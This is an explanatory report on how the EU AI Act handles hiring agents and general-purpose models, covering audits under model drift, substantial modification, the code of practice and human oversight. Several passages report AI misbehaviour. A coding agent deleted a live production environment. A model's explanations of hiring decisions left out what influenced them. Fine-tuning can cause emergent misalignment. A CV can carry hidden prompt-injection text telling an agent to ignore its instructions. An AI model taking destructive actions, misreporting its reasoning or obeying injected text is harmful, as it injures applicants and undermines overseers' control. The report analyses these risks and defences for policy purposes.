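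## What does an audit prove when the system keeps changing?

Suppose the employer does run that test and finds that its vacancy-filling agent treats men and women alike from the search to the interview. If the vendor moves the agent to a newer language model a month later, the good result applies to a system the employer no longer uses.

An audit of real hiring records has a similar problem, because a year of records can mix several versions of the system. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, half of each group before a new version replaces the old one. The old version advances 50 of the first 100 men and 50 of the first 100 women, and the new one advances 50 of the remaining men and 30 of the remaining women. Over the whole year the selection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women, so the impact ratio is 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But the version now in use has a ratio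 of 0.60.

### What can change without the employer retraining anything

An employer that never trains a model can still end up with a different agent. Any of these could change after an audit:

| What changes | Example | What the employer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor switches to a newer model | Only what the vendor announces |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The vendor adds "keep shortlists short" | Its own instructions, but often not the vendor's |
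| Tools | The agent gains access to a second résumé bank | New connections, but not changes inside the tool |
| Memory | The agent notes which candidates the manager liked | Whatever the product displays |
| Retrieved data | The résumé bank gains or loses members | Its own files, but not the outside bank's |
| Other agents | Candidates start using agents to write to the employer | The messages, but not how those agents work |

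Changes to an agent's memory may be the easiest to overlook. If a manager rejects three candidates with career gaps, the agent might store that as a preference and stop suggesting such candidates. This could exclude more women than men, even though nobody edited a prompt or installed an update.

Providers often test updates by sending a random share of users to the new version, as CERRE describes, so an employer could end up using different models to assess two people who applied the same morning.

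*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration of how much a version change can matter. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A more recent study by Rath, which Nannini and colleagues cite, found that groups of agents working together drifted in the meaning of their output, their coordination and their behaviour, and that the decline wasn't steady enough to extrapolate easily. These results concern general performance, so a hiring auditor can't use them to estimate how often an update changes the selection rates of men and women.

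### When a change requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act deals with change mainly through rules on "substantial modification". Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and a customer who made the change becomes its provider.

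CERRE applies this definition to a retailer's tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to decide promotions and adds a feature that analyses video, it has probably made a substantial modification. It's less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the vendor swaps in a newer language model. Any of these could change the results for different groups, though lowering the cut-off doesn't change the code. A lot depends on which changes the provider anticipated in the original assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

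Small changes can also add up. Suppose a tool starts with an impact ratio of 0.95 for women, and each of ten updates lowers it by 0.02. None of the updates looks substantial, but the ratio ends at 0.75. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules. That would suit Apple and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. The periodic check seems necessary if routine updates are exempt, since otherwise a vendor could avoid reassessment by making changes gradually.

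The definition of substantial modification matters even more for older tools. Under Article 111, a hiring tool already on the market when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 may remain exempt from them indefinitely unless someone substantially modifies it, according to the website humanxai (2026). Its vendor would have a strong incentive to call every update minor. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as substantial modification.

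### Approving changes in advance

If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the Act doesn't count changes to it as substantial when the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*).

US medical device regulation has a more developed version of this idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise future changes to a device's AI software. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025)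 explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change it covers. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review.

For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The plan could commit the company to testing each new version on the same set of scans and releasing it only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes.

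A hiring vendor could write a similar plan. It doesn't know what its model supplier will change next, but it can promise to run the same paired CV test on every new model and to reject any model with a gap above two percentage points. A general office agent would need a separate test and limit for each listed use.

The larger difference is that the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, while most providers of systems on the AI Act's high-risk list assess their own systems. A hiring vendor could therefore write a permissive plan and approve it itself.

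Plans that cover one system at a time can also miss effects on others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarms after surgery. The first program's vendor recalibrates it under a pre-declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program hasn't changed, but its designers tested it with the old scores, so it may now give worse warnings. An agent that relies on a résumé bank's search engine has the same weakness, because the bank can change its rankings without changing the agent.

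### A third of the original training

The Commission uses a different test for people who modify a general-purpose model. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is the amount of computation, or *compute*, measured in arithmetic operations:

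compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data) might use 10²¹ operations, which is 0.01% of the original compute and about 1/3,300 of the threshold.

It's easier to see how high the line is in terms of data. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the amount of training data, as the European Commission notes. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so:

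share of original compute ≈ fine-tuning data ÷ original training data

Suppose the original model was trained on 10 trillion words, and a recruitment firm fine-tunes it with one pass through 50,000 CVs of 1,000 words each. Those 50 million words are 0.0005% of the original data. The firm would need about 3.3 billion CVs to become a provider under this indicator.

The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

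None of this applies when a provider develops its own model further. The Commission treats all development after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but two versions that treat job applicants quite differently can still legally be the same model. An audit report that gives only the model's name therefore may not identify which version the auditor tested.

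Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause *emergent misalignment*, a significant and unexpected shift in behaviour. They add that fine-tuning on skewed demographic data could make a model discriminate in decisions about housing or car insurance. A new system prompt or a new set of documents to search can also change the output without using any training compute.

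They would keep the one-third compute line but add *consequence scanning*, a structured check for serious risks that a modification might create. It comes from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute line or if the scan found a major risk. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on data from a source with a known bias might fail it, however little compute it took.

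Hacker and Holweg would leave some failures mainly to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, rather than to rules for AI models. One such failure is a maintenance assistant endangering workers because it looks up an outdated manual. The fault is in the choice of documents, so a test that compared the assistant's answers with the same outdated manual wouldn't find it.

This is better than counting operations alone, but a company that scans its training data for likely problems may well miss emergent misalignment, which is unexpected by definition. The company would also be judging its own risk. Testing the model after fine-tuning would be more reliable, but Hacker and Holweg think requiring full tests every time would burden small companies too much.

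Provider status would offer job applicants limited protection in any case. Someone who modifies a model without systemic risk mainly has to document the change, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. They don't have to compare outcomes between groups. The high-risk rules for hiring systems require much more, and they apply regardless of how much compute was used.

### Does drift keep agents off the EU market?

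The early rules assumed that a system changes in distinct steps that somebody chooses and can date. Nannini and colleagues argue that some agents depart so far from this assumption that they can't legally go on sale for high-risk uses.

An agent may choose tools from a documented list or look up new files without a new assessment, as long as the provider tested this behaviour and covered it in the original one. An agent that retrains itself on users' data may need a new assessment if the provider didn't plan for the retraining. The hardest case is *behavioural drift*, because there is no update to assess. The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up memories that slowly change what it does.

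If a provider can't trace this drift, it can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that such a provider can't meet the Act's requirements on record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy and robustness (Article 15) and monitoring after sale (Article 72).

They also wrote in April 2026 that these requirements were "already binding", which is wrong for hiring agents, because the requirements were postponed to December 2027. The argument is therefore a warning about what providers will face then. Providers may not have many official technical standards to help them by that date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by that month, and it covers quality management.

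The reasoning mostly holds, but it depends heavily on the drift being untraceable. An agent that wipes its memory after each vacancy and has a fixed set of tools has much less room to drift in ways nobody can trace. Nannini and colleagues also don't show how common untraceable drift is in products on sale. Rath's study, their main evidence on measurement, found that drift can be measured, although current monitoring tools aren't designed to catch it.

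They also conclude too quickly that a provider who doesn't know why an agent changed can't know whether it still performs well. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life. A provider might be unable to explain why its agent now contacts different candidates, yet still show through regular tests that it contacts equally qualified men and women at the same rate. That would help meet Article 15, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 12 if the provider had no usable record of what the agent did.

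### Pinning, re-testing and monitoring

The simplest remedy is *version pinning*, in which the vendor keeps a customer on one dated version of the model until the customer agrees to move. This keeps the audit relevant for longer. Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping the original model, so that testers can run the same input through the original and customised models to see whether the customisation caused a fault. But pinning the model doesn't stop changes in memory, tools or data. CERRE's hospital alarm program was effectively pinned but could still get worse. A pinned customer may also miss an update that would have reduced bias.

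Re-testing after each update deals with the model better, and for a CV scorer it's cheap. Suppose changing the name on a CV changes the outcome about one time in ten. An employer that tests 960 CVs under two names can then estimate the gap to within about two percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 960) ≈ 0.02

The tester should also repeat the test on the unchanged version, since an agent's results vary from run to run. If the old version's impact ratio ranges from 0.86 to 0.94 over several runs, a result of 0.88 after an update is little evidence that the update changed anything, but 0.70 would be a good reason to stop using the new version.

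An employer can re-test a system only if it knows that something changed. The AI Act doesn't appear to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider, and CERRE finds it unclear what the provider must tell the customer about its own changes. Colorado has legislated for notices of "material updates", which at least addresses this problem directly.

With continuous monitoring, the employer or vendor tracks selection rates as applications arrive and investigates if they move too far, whether or not anyone has announced a change. This could catch a drop caused by the agent's memory or a change in the résumé bank, which testing only after model updates would miss.

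Repeated checks work much better for large employers than for small ones. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes about 385 people in each group, by the earlier formula for comparing groups. An employer with 20 male and 20 female applicants a week would wait about 19 weeks, during which the agent could treat women badly. A large employer could run a check every week, but if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. The employer would need a stricter limit for each check, which makes real problems harder to spot. Vendors could pool applicants from many employers, but only if those employers gave their agents similar instructions.

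Monitoring also lacks the main strength of New York's audits, the legally required independent auditor and public summary. A vendor that monitors itself can choose the limits and keep the results private. A better rule would replace the yearly calculation with continuous monitoring and have an outside auditor check the method, the limits and the alarms that the vendor dismissed.

The auditor would need good logs for this. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, automatic alerts, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. If each decision also carried a model version number, the auditor in the opening example could split the year in two and find the ratio of 0.60 that was not visible in the combined figure.

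Snapshots of memory are harder to justify, because they may contain applicants' personal data. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority advised setting strict retention periods for agents' memories and letting people have their data erased. Nannini and colleagues think one memory design can serve both audits and data protection if it is limited, open to audit and erasable. But if the employer erases a rejected applicant's data at her request, including from the snapshots, nobody can rerun her application exactly as the agent first processed it.

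## How did the EU add general-purpose models to the AI Act?

An employer that logs and re-tests its hiring agent still depends on a language model that another company trained. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, that company only had to cooperate "as appropriate" with whoever built the finished system, as Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The Commission assumed that the builder of a hiring tool would get the information it needed from its suppliers, and expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. By the time the Act became law in 2024, it had a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

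### The first warnings

In August 2021 more than 100 academics at Stanford University warned about *foundation models*, their name for models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for much the same thing. Science|Business' *New type of powerful artificial intelligence could make EU's new law obsolete* gives one reason for the concern. When Stanford researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a joke, "Two Muslims walked into a", two-thirds of its completions were violent. Its completions were far less likely to be offensive when the joke was about Christians, Sikhs or Jews.

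Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that was lobbying on the Act, argued that every product built on such a model, from chatbots to teaching materials, could inherit the flaw. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) adds that most language applications relied on only a few such models, so one flaw could affect many applications. The institute wanted the Act to treat foundation models as high-risk from the start.

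Percy Liang, a member of the Stanford group, shared the worry but preferred the Commission's focus on uses. He thought that people could evaluate a particular self-driving car system, but that nobody yet knew how to evaluate a foundation model in the abstract.

### What the governments proposed

The Council of the EU changed its position twice in about a year. Its November 2021 text did not cover general-purpose systems unless their intended purpose brought them under the Act. Brown objected that this would shift the work of complying from large American and Chinese developers to the small European companies that build on their models.

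In May 2022, France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, reversed the earlier approach. Its text applied most of the high-risk duties, including risk management and data governance, to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use. Providers could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to do so because the list of those uses was short.

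The governments settled their final text in November 2022 and formally adopted it on 6 December. The text still applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected that such a central question belonged in the law itself. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The Act was supposed to focus on dangerous uses, and most uses of a general model are harmless.

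Between those two dates, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. By January it had an estimated 100 million users.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

The European Parliament hadn't yet adopted its position, so it could still react. An April 2023 draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI*, called for specific duties on foundation models so that companies along the supply chain would share responsibility fairly. It left out simple multi-purpose systems that couldn't be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

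Parliament's amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023, put duties on providers of every foundation model, whatever its purpose (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts. They also had to examine their data sources for possible biases and mitigate them, test the model, document it for the companies that would build on it, and register it in an EU database. Neither the Council's versions nor the final Act contains such a broad duty to look for bias in models.

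Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* defends the idea on the grounds that a developer usually knows about some risks before release, even though it can't foresee every use. OpenAI, for example, knew that GPT-4's training data had language biases, because over 60% of websites are in English.

Boine and Rolnick considered Parliament's version a significant improvement but doubted that companies could comply with all of it. It required "appropriate levels" of predictability, but nobody can test a model on every prompt in every context. They also disliked how much it relied on self-assessment. If two companies have similar models, the one that is more candid about risks will probably reach the market later.

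The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks give both sides some support. Bias grew with realistic prompts, so a check on the model alone could easily have missed it. But with a closed model, only the developer could have applied their remedy.

### The dispute of late 2023

France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach that autumn, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that foundation-model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. They argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

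Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It had two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, keeping the two tiers but changing much of their content.

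| | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that puts a model in the upper tier by presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Also enough for the upper tier | One factor the Commission may consider |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers | Only providers in the upper tier |
| Fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
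| General-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose | Must meet adapted high-risk requirements | No equivalent article |

The lower compute threshold brought in more models, but the change to the business-user rule probably matters more for discrimination, because even a model trained with fairly little compute can affect many job applicants if thousands of employers use it.

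The draft's last rule would also have helped with the office agent. A footnote said that a provider wanting to exclude high-risk uses should have to use technical measures to block them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. The final Act doesn't require this, so a provider can exclude those uses through consistent instructions and marketing alone.

Kutterer found it hard to say whether critics were right that the deal had abandoned the risk-based approach. The deal added a new risk category, but a model falls into it mainly because of what it can do, regardless of how it is used.

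### Duties for every general-purpose model

The EU added general-purpose models through Chapter V of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The chapter covers models that display "significant generality". A recital suggests that this includes models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that instead use a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

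European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for the providers of these models:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who opt out of text and data mining
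- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations unless their model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

These rules mention bias only briefly. Annex XI, which sets out the documentation for authorities, requires providers to describe their methods of detecting "identifiable biases, where applicable", but a provider that used none has little to describe. Annex XII, which sets out what customers get, doesn't mention bias. A vendor building a CV scorer could still argue that it needs this information to meet its own duty to examine data for bias, and Article 53 supports that argument. If the model provider refuses, the vendor can now complain to the European Commission through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream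 providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

### Models with systemic risk

The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the threshold as it stood in July 2026, which was unchanged: the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers usually estimate the compute for a language model like this:

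training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. GPT-3, the model whose completions about Muslims alarmed the Stanford researchers, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. It needed about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold, so it would fall well outside the upper tier.

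According to the Future of Life Institute, a recital in the AI Act says thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute gives a reasonable first estimate of capability but reveals very little about bias, since two developers could use the same amount to train models that treat job applicants quite differently.

Meeting the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. None of them concerns how the model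 treats different groups. But the Commission could use the criteria on users to designate a model below the threshold that many employers have adopted.

*Article 55* (Future of Life Institute) gives providers in the upper tier four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

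The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### The code of practice

These duties are too general to follow without more detail, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with help from companies, governments and civil society. The experts published the final version on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

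The code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes a cycle in which a company first identifies the systemic risks from its model and writes scenarios for how each could happen. The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.

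Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, mainly by using *risk tiers*, which it must define by what the model can do. One tier might be "can guide a beginner through a known cyberattack" and the next "can find and exploit new weaknesses without help". The company says in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards, such as filtering the training data or restricting who can use the model, and repeat the cycle before it proceeds.

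The company must complete the cycle before putting a model on the market and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must update the report if the model's capabilities, tools or uses change materially. If the change is deliberate, the company must update the report before it puts the new version on the market.

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

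- helping someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident
- people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Discrimination is not on the list, although manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

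### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, did include "large-scale discrimination" among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. The draft's first guiding principle was alignment with EU law and values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

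The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Companies could decide whether to select anything from that list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* says the drafters seem to have reasoned that human rights risks were not among the main risks from high-impact capabilities.

Critics objected that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination in its examples of systemic risk. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, people who had negotiated the Act made the broader argument that the provider of an upper-tier model has to assess all the systemic risks the model may pose, including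 those to fundamental rights. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter (CDT, 2025) that the draft would make a poor basis for a later technical standard. They added that an international scientific report on AI safety had recognised risks to fundamental rights.

The drafters' reading has some support in the Act, because a systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small and old models also discriminate, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, so discrimination doesn't simply grow with capability as the danger of an AI-assisted cyberattack does.

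But the legislators added fundamental rights to the definition of systemic risk after the Spanish draft had left them out, and they presumably expected this to make a difference. According to Recital 110 (European Union, 2024), systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and "model fairness" influences them. A biased employer can turn an applicant away from one job, but if thousands of employers rank applicants with the same biased model, they could all turn the same person away. The critics seem to have the better legal argument, at least for models that many employers use.

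### What the final text says

The final code partly reversed this change, so signatories can't ignore discrimination entirely. Appendix 1.1 requires companies to draw on a set of examples, including risks to non-discrimination and privacy, when they compile their first list of possible risks. Another appendix names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk.

A provider can still drop discrimination at the next step, when it analyses each risk on its list and keeps only those it considers systemic. This filter doesn't apply to the four compulsory risks. If a provider lists "biased hiring at many employers", for example, it then asks whether this risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could answer no, because much weaker models also score CVs unfairly, and the code would then require no further work on that risk. It could also answer yes, because only a capable model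 can run the whole hiring process for thousands of employers.

The report to the AI Office must describe how the provider identified risks, so the Office can challenge a weak explanation. The public may not see that explanation, because signatories publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Incident reporting may be more useful. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to report within 15 days of learning that their model led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This applies even if the signatory never classified discrimination as a systemic risk. The first report must name the victim or affected group. But the signatory has to find out about the breach first, and rejected applicants often don't know that a model assessed them.

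### Which assumptions survive

Chapter V no longer relies on most of the assumptions behind the older rules.

| Assumption | High-risk rules | Chapter V and the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | The intended purpose decides which duties apply | Generality decides whether the chapter applies, and compute or capability decides the tier |
| Known affected group | The provider considers the people it intends the system to be used on | The provider considers society or the EU market, and incident reports identify victims afterwards |
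| Static model | Substantial modifications need a new assessment | Upper-tier providers assess the model throughout its life |
| Comparison between groups | Instructions report performance for particular groups where appropriate | No requirement |

The first three changes make sense for general-purpose models, because developers can measure a model's training compute and test its capabilities even though they don't know who will use it or for what. The rule that new tools can trigger a new report is particularly useful for agents, because a model that gains access to a résumé bank may become much riskier without any retraining.

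The fourth change leaves a gap because risk tiers based on capability measure discrimination poorly. A more capable model may be fairer or less fair than its predecessor. The code also lets companies do less work on a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. For cyberattacks, a lower score on a hacking test is fairly good evidence of safety, but a lower score on a general capability test wouldn't show that a model treats women and men alike.

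For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the code lets providers use other criteria where capability tiers don't fit. A provider could run paired CV tests on each new model and set a maximum gap in results, but no provision requires this.

Most of the AI Act's protection against discrimination is therefore still in the postponed high-risk rules, which require checks on data and reporting on particular groups. It is reasonable to make the company that builds a hiring tool responsible for this work, since it knows the task and can test the tool. General anti-discrimination law also still applies to employers.

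This arrangement works less well for uses that the high-risk rules may not cover, such as the household assistant that passes over plumbers with foreign-sounding names. Chapter V still applies to the model, but the provider would have to check for this bias only if it had first decided that the bias was a systemic risk.

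## Do the EU rules reach AI agents?

The AI Act covers AI agents, such as the household assistant that books plumbers, but doesn't define the term. Legislators agreed on the Act's main provisions in December 2023, before companies sold highly capable agents. The Act divides the duties among several companies, and the duties that deal with discrimination take effect last.

### The Commission's position

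The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover" agents, so they aren't a separate category. An agent usually contains a GPAI model, and its interface makes the whole product an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems therefore both apply.

The EU's definition of an AI system fits agents well. It describes a machine-based system that has "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and produces outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that emails candidates and fills in calendars clearly qualifies. Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left out a separate category for agents so the definition wouldn't need updating whenever designs changed.

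An agent's abilities may also affect how the underlying model is classified. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. A model below the compute threshold could therefore be designated because it runs agents well.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). In November the AI Office was still asking outside advisers to discuss agents as a possible topic for future advice (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

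### Three companies and one vacancy

For example, one company trains a language model, a vendor uses it to build an agent sold specifically for recruitment, and an employer uses the agent to fill a vacancy.

| Company | What the AI Act requires now | What it adds on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for upper-tier models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Nothing new for the model itself |
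| Agent builder | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; avoid banned practices such as harmful manipulation | Manage risks, check data for bias, meet accuracy requirements, and build in logs and human oversight |
| Employer | Avoid banned practices | Follow the builder's instructions, appoint someone to oversee the agent, monitor it, and tell candidates about it |

These companies know different things, so they can't all do the same risk assessment. In the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, about a report by the nonprofit The Future Society, Staes-Polet (2025) suggests that the model provider map the broad ways an agent could cause harm. Companies further along the chain would then work out more specific scenarios, and the deployer might only fill in a form. For the recruitment agent, the model provider might record that its model can treat people differently because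 of their names. The builder would test whether the agent contacts fewer women from a résumé bank, and the employer would record which job it is filling and who checks the shortlist.

Staes-Polet puts particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most expertise and resources. This makes sense for problems inside the model, which a builder often can't fix. The argument is less convincing for a skewed shortlist, because the builder chose the search tool and wrote the standing instructions.

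A company that makes both the model and the agent has both sets of duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans for such a company, while national authorities enforce them for most other builders. Two very similar recruitment agents could therefore have different regulators.

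### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 can move a provider's duties from the company that built a system to another company. Suppose a staffing agency buys an office agent whose vendor has consistently ruled out its use in hiring. The agency connects the agent to a résumé bank, writes instructions for screening warehouse workers, and offers the result to 30 employers. The agency has given the agent a high-risk purpose, so from December 2027 the agency would have a provider's duties, while the employers would remain deployers.

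It makes sense to give the agency these duties, because it designed the screening and can compare selection rates across its clients. But a vendor that ruled out hiring uses doesn't have to help, so the agency would need to secure documentation and testing support by contract, ideally before buying the agent.

### Can a person stop an agent in time?

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. A CV scorer produces no more scores once someone stops it, but an agent may already have placed an order or moved money, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse those actions.

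Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 wrongly treats stopping an AI system as straightforward. One of their examples is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service.

Suppose the recruitment agent misreads an instruction and sends a rejection email every two seconds. A manager notices after five minutes and stops it, but 150 people have already received the email. The manager can write to them again, though some may have accepted other jobs by then.

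The builder could avoid much of this by holding every rejection for an hour, or until a manager approves it. Few applicants would mind the delay. But approval does little good if the manager has 400 rejections to review and stops reading them. It also does little good if the agent's explanations leave out what influenced it, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks. Gardhouse and Oueslati therefore want more attention to automatic logs and to software that detects unusual behaviour.

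If the builder puts the approval rule only in the agent's instructions, the model may fail to follow it. An applicant could also hide text in a CV telling the agent to ignore its instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model. For example, the email software could block any rejection that a manager hasn't approved, whatever the model outputs.

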